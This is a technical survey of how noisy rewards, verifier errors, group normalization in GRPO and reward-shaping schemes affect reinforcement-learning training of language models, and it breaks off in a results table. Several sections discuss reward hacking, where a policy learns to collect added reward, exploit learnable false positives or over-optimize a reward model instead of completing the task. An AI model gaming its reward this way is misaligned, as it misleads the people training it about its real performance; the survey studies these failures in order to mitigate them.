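*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to analyse GRPO. If the error averages zero, has variance τ² and is unrelated to quality, the reward variance is Var[f] + τ². The signal-to-noise ratio within the group is Var[f]/τ², and when it is below 1, most of the variation in the scores is noise.

If two answers differ in quality by 0.01 and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the better answer gets the higher score only 64% of the time. With a quality gap of 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

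The effect of an error also depends on its source. A language model acting as a judge may give the same answer a different score each time, but these random errors tend to cancel over many training steps. A reward model usually gives the same answer the same score, so an error caused by the answer's wording does not cancel. It becomes part of the reward, and training can optimize for it. Scoring the same answer repeatedly reveals only the random errors.

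Averaging several scores can reduce noise, but it can also shrink the signal. *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) trained a model to make slide presentations using a weighted average of six scores. Three came from language models and had a noise level of about 0.10, while the other three had almost none. The noise in the average was about 0.03. However, if two presentations differ by 0.2 in visual design alone, which has 15% of the weight, their averages differ by only 0.03. Averaging therefore reduces this difference from twice the noise level to about equal to it.

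### A bound on the signal-to-noise ratio

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, apply the same idea to the gradient. They define the ratio for one prompt as the size of the true gradient divided by the typical error in estimating it from G answers. With a noise level σ (the standard deviation of the error), they prove that

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √(G · Var[r]) / σ.

The true gradient is at most the reward standard deviation times the typical size of ∇log π(y|x). The noise in the scores causes an estimation error of at least σ/√G times that size. The proof divides the first bound by the second, which cancels the unknown size of ∇log π(y|x).

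With 16 answers, a reward variance of 0.25 and a noise level of 0.1, the ratio is at most 20. Quadrupling the number of answers doubles the bound.

The bound is too generous when noise dominates. Var[r] includes the noise, so the right-hand side never falls below √G, even if the scores are pure noise and the true gradient is zero. The noise averages out of the true gradient, so the same proof works with the variance of quality alone:

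signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √(G · Var[f]) / σ.

With 16 answers, a noise level of 0.1 and a quality standard deviation of 0.01, the published bound is about 4 and the tighter bound is 0.4. A ratio of 1 would require at least 100 answers.

Updates that consist only of noise still change the model. Wang and colleagues show that the expected squared distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 400 independent updates of equal typical size, the weights are typically 20 times as far from their starting point as after one update. A steady signal of that size would have moved them 400 times as far, in a useful direction.

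### Reasoning collapse in agents

*RAGEN-2* studies agents that write out their reasoning before they act. Most of its experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with 8 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt. The tasks included Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, in which the agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes.

During training, the agents' reasoning stayed varied for any given prompt but depended less and less on the prompt. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. They detect it by taking a piece of reasoning and computing the probability that the model would write it for each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, the prompt that produced it usually gives the highest probability. Under complete collapse, that happens only at the rate of chance, which is one time in eight for a batch of eight prompts.

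Entropy does not reveal this collapse because it can stay high within each prompt. Across training runs, one version of the prompt-matching measure correlated at 0.39 with task success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. The matching measure also fell before task success did.

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to low reward variance. They sorted prompts by reward variance and found that the gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the combined gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus stayed about the same. When a prompt's rewards barely vary, these two terms therefore dominate the update, and neither depends on whether the reasoning suits the prompt.

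To test this explanation, they trained separate models on Sokoban, each on only one quarter of the prompts at every step. Rewards in this game can exceed 10, so their variances are large.

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Success rate | Dependence of reasoning on prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
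| Lowest variance | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

This is good evidence that flat rewards harm training, but we can learn little from it about noisy scores. Sokoban is deterministic, so the same actions always earn the same reward and σ is zero. The bound on the signal-to-noise ratio is then infinite, so it doesn't limit the ratio.

FrozenLake provides a better test of noise because the agent's moves can fail at random. The researchers compared ordinary training with filtered training, which kept only the highest-variance prompts that together accounted for 90% of the total variance. Filtering clearly helped when up to half of the moves were random, but its advantage disappeared at 80–100%, where differences in reward mostly reflected luck.

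In the main PPO runs, filtering prompts by variance raised the peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. It reduced success by 5 points in one FrozenLake run with GRPO, where all the prompts had similar variances. The filter therefore works only if variance differs between prompts and mostly reflects quality.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

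Consider two groups of four answers, one with nearly equal scores and the other with widely spaced ones.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Mean-only advantages | Normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.701, 0.702, 0.703, 0.704 | 0.0011 | −0.0015, −0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0015 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.34 | −0.45, −0.15, 0.15, 0.45 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The mean-only advantages in the second group are 300 times as large as those in the first, but the normalized advantages are the same in both groups. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant that multiplies them.

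The division rescales quality and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio within a group, but it does change how much each group contributes to the batch. Suppose two prompts have the same noise level of 0.02, but quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 for one and 0.003 for the other. In large groups, the advantages have the following typical sizes.

| Prompt | Mean-only: quality part | Mean-only: noise part | Normalized: quality part | Normalized: noise part |
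|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear differences | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.067 |
| Nearly flat | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.148 | 0.989 |

With mean-only advantages, the noise from the flat prompt is a fifteenth the size of the useful signal from the other prompt, but after normalization the two are almost equal.

In a related result, Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum error of the normalized gradient estimate is proportional to σ²/Var[r]. This minimum is about 220 times as high for the flat prompt as for the other one. It is bounded, though, because Var[r] includes σ², so the fraction never exceeds 1.

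In a group of two, normalization keeps only the order of the scores, which can change which answer training favours. Suppose answer A always scores 0.5, while answer B scores 0.4 in 80% of cases and 1.0 in 20%. B has the higher average, 0.52, so training that only subtracts the mean favours it slightly. But A scores higher in 80% of comparisons, so training on normalized scores strongly favours A.

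*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the division can also change the outcome in larger groups. It studied a reward with a bonus for answers that differed from the rest of the group's. In the paper's calculations for groups of four, the policy settled at an 87.5% probability of giving the best answer without the division and 68.6% with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 69.5%.

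### The constant in the denominator and batch-wide normalization

The small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation also shrinks the advantages of any group whose standard deviation is not much larger than the constant. The table shows the advantage of the top answer in the two example groups under several rules.

| Rule | Scores 0.701 to 0.704 | Scores 0.1 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
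| Group normalization, no constant | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Constant of 0.0001 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| Constant of 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.30 |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | 0.006 | 1.90 |
| Mean-only | 0.0015 | 0.45 |

A constant close to the noise level can thus limit the influence of nearly flat groups while barely affecting the others. The right constant depends on the reward's scale. If all the scores were 100 times smaller, a constant of 0.01 would also suppress the group with clear differences.

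Batch-wide normalization subtracts each group's own mean but divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch. This preserves the 300-fold difference between the two groups and keeps the overall size of the update steady. But if every group in the batch is nearly flat, that standard deviation is small too, and noise dominates the update.

Some versions also subtract the batch mean instead of the group mean. In this example, all four answers in the nearly flat group would have advantages of about 0.3 because their prompt has a higher average score than the other prompt. This shared offset only adds sampling noise.

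### Normalizing several rewards

When answers receive more than one reward, such as scores for correctness and style, it matters whether the algorithm normalizes each reward separately or only their sum.

| Correctness | Style | Advantage from the normalized sum | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −1.01 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.71 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 2 |

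If the algorithm normalizes the sum of the correctness and style rewards, correctness dominates because its scores vary more. If it normalizes each reward separately, a difference of 0.01 in style counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. This is useful if the style scores are accurate but fall within a narrow range, and harmful if the difference is noise.

Normalizing the sum can give style a large effect on the advantages. If all four answers are correct, only style varies, and the same difference of 0.01 produces advantages of −1 and 1. This can lead to reward hacking, as a later section describes.

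Li and colleagues compared two ways of combining an answer's quality score with its diversity score, which measures how much the answer differs in meaning from the rest of its group. One method normalized the two scores separately and added them, and the other multiplied the original scores. Multiplication did slightly better on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following (55.2% against 53.2%), and about the same on creative writing (68.8% against 69.2%). Li and colleagues chose multiplication for their method, DARLING, partly because it needs no weights to balance the two scores.

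### The DARLING ablation

Li and colleagues also tested the division itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt and scoring their quality with a reward model. Each pair of runs in the table used the same reward, one with the division and one without. The first two measures are win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the third is the number of distinct answers the model gives to the same prompt.

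| Reward | AlpacaEval, with → without | Creative writing, with → without | Distinct answers, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × variety of wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × variety of meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The exception, a fall of 0.9 points in creative writing, is well within the uncertainty of about 3 to 4 points on each score. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1 from an automatic checker.

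Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to noise, since the reward model's scores are dense and noisy while the checker's are sparse and nearly noise-free. The study did not measure the noise, so its results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Removing the division also shifts weight towards prompts with large quality differences, which might help even with accurate scores.

### When dividing helps

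Dividing by the group's standard deviation is useful when small score differences are reliable. In the Pythia experiment described earlier, Razin and colleagues multiplied an accurate reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. Group normalization would almost completely undo this scaling if the constant in the denominator is small enough. It also helps when a reward model ranks answers well but uses a narrower range of scores for some prompts than for others.

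Dividing by the standard deviation can also give more weight to hard problems. With accurate rewards of 0 or 1 and very large groups, the division multiplies the gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. In the two-answer example, the gradient at p = 0.5 is about 25 times as large as at p = 0.01 before the division, but only about 5 times as large after it.

The benefit is much smaller at practical group sizes. With eight answers, the ratio falls only from 25 to about 18, because most groups at a 1% success rate contain no successes and still contribute nothing. The division also gives the same extra weight to problems that the policy already solves 99% of the time.

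One comparison in *RAGEN-2* strongly favours dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does and Dr. GRPO does not. On FrozenLake, where the agent earns a reward only by reaching the goal, GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9% and Dr. GRPO reached 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within one point of each other. The division may not explain the whole gap on FrozenLake, since Dr. GRPO also changes how answer length affects the update.

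### Errors in right-or-wrong rewards

A checker that scores answers 0 or 1 can make two kinds of error. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a correct one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates into one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, while a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference between the two averages is J. Under group normalization, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is therefore

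J / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. With mean-only advantages, the gap is simply J.

- When J is above zero, correct answers earn more on average, and training moves the policy towards them.
- When J is zero, the checker rewards correct and wrong answers equally often. The average push is zero, and the policy drifts at random.
- When J is below zero, wrong answers earn more, and training makes the policy worse.

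Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by adding random errors to the test results of Python programs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty, and repeated each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
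| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that part of it came from long answers that hit the token limit and automatically scored zero, which would have lowered the effective J further.

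The two settings with J = 0.3 show that false positives did more harm than false negatives. The advantage gap helps explain this. At a success rate of 12.8%, s is 0.19 with only false negatives, which gives a gap of about 1.56, and 0.44 with only false positives, which gives a gap of about 0.68. When most answers are wrong, false positives, unlike false negatives, add a lot of variance to the rewards.

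On hard problems, the same effect cancels much of the benefit of dividing. At a success rate of 1%, the gap is about 10 with a perfect checker. It falls to 8.4 if the checker rejects 30% of correct answers and to 1.7 with the error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, although J is 0.7 in both noisy cases.

Rad and colleagues argue that as long as J is positive, noise affects the speed of learning but not the final result. Their theory supports this if training has no KL penalty and continues indefinitely. Their experiments do not confirm it, because the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training ended. The theory predicts a lasting loss when there is a KL penalty, because the policy settles where the weakened reward signal balances the penalty's pull towards the starting model.

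### Error rates in practice

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect verifiers. In one test on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J (one minus the two error rates) of about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Error rates can vary with difficulty. A verifier in another study rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

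Several studies found that training can tolerate a lot of random error. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning.

In another study, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that individual errors break ties. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a 10% error rate gives at least one of them a false reward 57% of the time. If exactly one gets a false reward, group normalization gives it an advantage of 2.65. Reversing all eight rewards keeps them tied, so the advantages stay at zero.

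The formula for J assumes that errors are random given whether an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can learn to trigger can cause a plateau or collapse, even if they are rare at first.

If the error rates are known, subtracting the false-positive rate from every reward and dividing by J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, makes the average reward correct. This correction only shifts and rescales the scores, so group normalization cancels it. The correction methods in the review therefore act after normalization. One of them raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker's false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

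### Random rewards that raised scores

Some models have improved even with rewards that carried no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several faulty rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Incorrect answer used as the reference | 24.1 points |
| Random, with a 50% chance of scoring 1 | 21.4 points |
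| Correct format only | 13.8 points |

The random reward has a J of zero and a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for scores of 0 and 1. All of that variance is noise, so the simple theory predicts no systematic improvement. In Rad and colleagues' Python experiment, training at J = 0 raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Shao and colleagues also found that faulty rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

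Their explanation is that GRPO's clipping favours behaviour that is already common. Suppose the algorithm stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches the limit at 0.06, but one at 0.9 never does, because the limit would be 1.08. Random updates could therefore strengthen what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasons in the style of computer code, which tends to help on these problems.

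*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also tests newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen. Training on these with correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random rewards gave unstable and at most marginal gains, and inverted rewards caused a rapid collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the memorization explanation, hypothesizing that faulty rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

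*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) partly disputes both explanations. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, and that contamination may not be the full explanation because researchers have observed it only in test sets. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

The effect of random rewards depends on the starting model and the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless sequences of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the sequence came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The proposed explanation is that random updates can make an ability more usable if the model already has it and the prompt can bring it out.

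Changing the prompt can produce a similar gain without any training. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, one irrelevant prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the gain from better prompting before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

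A rising test score does not prove that the reward was informative. A control run with the same model, prompts and training settings but random rewards shows how much of the gain would have happened without an informative reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend such controls, along with tests on more than one model family and on benchmarks published after the model's training data was collected.

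## Reward shaping: partial credit, extra terms and ceilings

Reward shaping adds terms to the reward or transforms it, which can create differences between scores, whereas group normalization can only enlarge existing ones. If three programs pass two, five and nine of ten tests, an all-or-nothing reward gives all three a score of 0. A shaped reward of 0.1 per passed test gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. However, the policy may learn to collect the added reward instead of completing the task.

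### Shaping that preserves the best policy

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates this risk with a bicycle on a short track. Each move scores −1 point and reaching the goal scores 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward is then worth 2 points and a move back −1, so riding back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. A bicycle that does this forever collects more points than one that reaches the goal. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

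Subtracting 3 points for every move away from the goal solves the problem, because a round trip then earns no bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this idea. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards sum to

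γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can change it. Every policy's expected total reward from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

The argument requires the potential to depend only on the state. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach the final state, where no further reward is available. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make an inferior policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

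The designer usually has to estimate the ideal potential, which is the expected future reward under the best policy. In one of their grid worlds, where an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated it as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

### Why this does not fix a flat landscape

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. All answers to a prompt start from the same state, so potential-based shaping changes each answer's total reward by the same amount. Subtracting the group mean removes this change, and answers that had equal rewards before shaping still have equal rewards after it.

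If the algorithm instead assigns rewards token by token, the potential acts as a baseline that depends on the text so far. It can make the gradient estimate less noisy without changing the true gradient. A good potential can therefore help identify which steps matter, as the progress rewards on the graph-search task were meant to do, but it cannot create a true gradient for a flat prompt.

A designer who wants to separate finished answers that tie under the original reward has to give up this guarantee. The shaped reward will then differ from the true reward by more than a constant on some answers, and the effect depends on which answers those are.

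### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) call such differences reward errors and classify them by their effect on the true reward during training. They analyse a single prompt with a finite set of answers and exact gradients. In the simplest case, each answer has its own logit, which changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, as in the analysis by Mei and colleagues. An answer's logit therefore rises only if its proxy reward is above the policy's current average.

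| Reward error | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training moves towards the bad answer, which is reward hacking |
| A bad answer that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can stall on the bad answer |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Benign | The average only rises, so the answer never becomes attractive |
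| A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Benign | Its low probability limits its influence |
| A middling answer that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy does not stall on the middling answer |

The third row has an exception, since a low score for the best answer is harmful.

The guarantee behind the fourth row is weak for long runs, so an error on a rare answer can become important. Suppose the error is 1 point, the answers' feature vectors have length 1, and the error is allowed to change the policy by at most 0.1 in total variation distance. The guarantee then requires the wrongly scored answers to start with a combined probability below about 0.00001 for one unit of training time, and below about 0.0000000004 for two.

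### How a middling answer stalls training

In one simulation, the best answer scores 1, a middling answer 0.8, and three bad answers −1. The best answer starts with a probability of 5%, the middling one with 50%, and the bad ones share the rest. Shang and colleagues compared training on these true rewards with training on a reward that also gives the middling answer −1. The table's figures come from the logits' rates of change, and its time estimates come from following the gradient continuously.

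| | True reward | Middling answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial change in the best answer's logit | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Initial change in the middling answer's logit | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Reward variance at the start | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Time until the best answer reaches 50% | tens of thousands of units | about 9 units |

With the true reward, the middling answer's logit initially rises eight times as fast as the best answer's. The best answer's probability falls to about 0.02% before it recovers. By then almost every sampled answer scores 0.8, and the reward variance is below 0.001. With the altered reward, only the best answer scores above the average reward, so its probability rises from the start.

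The faster run starts with the lower reward variance. Shang and colleagues point out that the true reward is slow here because its variance collapses during training. Measuring variance only at the start would therefore favour the wrong reward.

They prove that, in general, if the best answer starts with probability p, training on the true reward takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13), while training on the altered reward takes time at most proportional to 1/p. The ratio of the two bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, but slowly, rising only by a factor of 1.7 when p falls a thousandfold. The theorem also requires the bad answers to start with a combined probability in a narrow range, 4% to 8% in this example. In the simulations, that probability started at 35% to 45%, and the policy still stalled with both sampled and exact gradients.

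The stall also depends on how similar the middling and best answers are. If their features point in opposing directions, the stall is longer and the policy may never reach the best answer. If their features are similar, learning the middling answer can help the policy reach the best one, and if they are extremely similar, rewarding the middling answer may even be necessary.

### Partial credit

Partial credit deliberately creates intermediate scores. Suppose a prompt sets two requirements, one easy and one hard. The policy meets both in 2% of its answers, only the easy one in 78%, and neither in 20%. In the table, "push" is the probability of an answer type times its advantage.

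| | Half a point per requirement | One point for meeting both |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards meeting both | +0.012 | +0.020 |
| Push towards meeting only the easy one | +0.070 | −0.016 |
| Chance that 8 answers tie | 14% | 85% |
| Chance that 96 answers tie | almost 0 | 14% |

Partial credit removes most of the ties between rewards, but most of the reinforcement goes to answers that meet only the easy requirement. The all-or-nothing reward steers the policy toward complete successes but gives no signal until the policy happens to produce one.

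Shang and colleagues compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward, using GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B. They added the same two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 general prompts. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct gave similar results.

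However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the main setting, it succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the remaining runs the model learned neither requirement. The experiment also gave the model more chances to find a complete success by using 96 answers per prompt, compared with 8 or 16 in many of the studies described earlier.

Starting probabilities did not fully predict the outcome either. With some pairs of requirements, the model quickly learned both from partial credit despite a large initial gap. With the all-or-nothing reward, it sometimes failed on these pairs, mostly when it almost never met both requirements at the start.

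Changing the reward during training can combine the advantages of partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues on tasks that the starting model almost never solves. In that work, starting with partial credit and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward gave better results than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. The early phase makes complete successes common enough to learn from, and the switch removes the incentive to stop at partial solutions.

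### Added diversity terms

Another way to break ties is to reward a property unrelated to correctness. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, trained models on questions about opinions, ethics and social bias with the reward

δ · accuracy + (1 − δ) · diversity.

The diversity score averages eight measures of an answer's text, including the range of its vocabulary and the variety of its sentence patterns. Two correct answers rarely have the same diversity score, so the rewards within a GRPO group still differ even when all the answers are equally accurate.

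Wang, Fan and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues to claim that the added term leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee does not apply, because the diversity score depends on the finished answer and is not a difference of potentials. All correct answers are equally good without the term, but adding it makes the best policy give the correct answer with the most varied text. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and δ is below 0.5, a varied wrong answer can score higher than a plain correct one.

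Group normalization cancels the term's weight when the answers are all correct or all wrong, so a small weight does not keep the term's influence small. The earlier example with style scores shows the first case, and the next section describes the second.

The gains over ordinary GRPO were modest. The table averages accuracy over six tasks, three of which were not part of the training.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with diversity term |
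|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.8% | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 80.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.7% | 80.9% |

For the first model, the term raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 1.8 points but lowered it by 2.7 on ethics and 2.5 on common-sense questions. It did preserve variety. On a set of questions about global opinions, the chance that at least one of five answers was correct rose during training with the term and fell without it.

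DARLING multiplies quality and diversity scores, which avoids rewarding wrong answers for being varied. But if every answer in a group has an accuracy of 0, the products are also 0, so all the answers still get the same reward.

### Judging reward models by harmful errors

The classification of errors also suggests a better way to measure the accuracy of learned reward models. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every misranked pair as a failure. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that does not count a misranked pair if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. For example, suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4, while the policy's answers average 0.6. Training won't move the policy toward either answer, so the wrong order usually does little damage.

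Four language models were each trained with each of 13 reward models, with ArmoRM as the true reward, as in the Pythia experiment. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

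The measure also gives a perfect score to a reward model that rates both answers in every pair below the policy's average, even if some of the preferred answers are the best available.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

The shaping methods described so far add differences where the reward has too few. With learned reward models, designers often try to do the opposite and shrink differences at the top of the scale, where the scores are least reliable.

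Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a transformation from a simple goal: the trained policy should produce the starting model's answers, filtered for being good. Each answer should then have a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · P(good)^(1/β). With a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u/β) for a reward u, so the right reward is u = log P(good). If "good" means that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer, the Bradley-Terry model gives

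u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the two answers.

Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. A reward model's scores probably cannot separate two such answers reliably, so the tenfold shift would mostly reflect noise.

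The reference determines where the curve begins to flatten. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 answers from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of the scores as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that."

The transformation also changes how rewards for two qualities combine. An answer that beats the references 90% of the time on both qualities has the same total raw reward as one that beats them 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The sum of the transformed rewards represents the probability that an answer is good on both counts, provided the two judgments are independent, and this probability is 1.8 times as high for the balanced answer. In PPO experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, transformed rewards gave higher win rates than raw rewards for the same divergence from the starting model.

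### A bounded reward

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a learned reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the centred sigmoid

σ(r − r_ref),

averaged over one or more reference answers from the starting model. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. At the start of training, the policy's answers score about the same as the references, which is where the sigmoid is steepest.

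For comparison, Fu and colleagues tested a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, which rises slowly at first and then abruptly. The table shows how much each reward increases when the raw score rises by one point.

| Raw score relative to the reference | Hard ceiling at 3 | Log-sigmoid | Centred sigmoid | Slow-starting sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | almost 0 |
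| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| From 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| From 4 to 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With the slow-starting curve, the policy begins on an artificial plateau. The policy's win rate was lower early in training, and reward hacking followed. Uncentred sigmoids also did worse than centred ones, because the policy's first scores may fall on a flat part of the curve.

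### What a ceiling gives up

A ceiling limits over-optimization by deliberately flattening the reward at high scores. If β = 0.04 and two answers' raw scores differ by one point, the best policy without shaping favours the higher-scoring answer by a factor of about 72 billion. With the centred sigmoid, the factor is about 320 if the scores are 0 and 1 relative to the reference, and only 1.3 if they are 4 and 5.

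This is useful if the difference between 4 and 5 is a reward model error. If it reflects real quality, the policy loses most of the incentive to improve. The centred sigmoid is also nearly flat at the bottom, so a policy whose answers are far worse than the reference gets little signal for improving. The log-sigmoid keeps almost the full difference there.

Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid score tracked the win rate up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a raw score 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope, so its ceiling slows over-optimization in the unreliable range but does not stop it.

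### Results with bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate against the supervised starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
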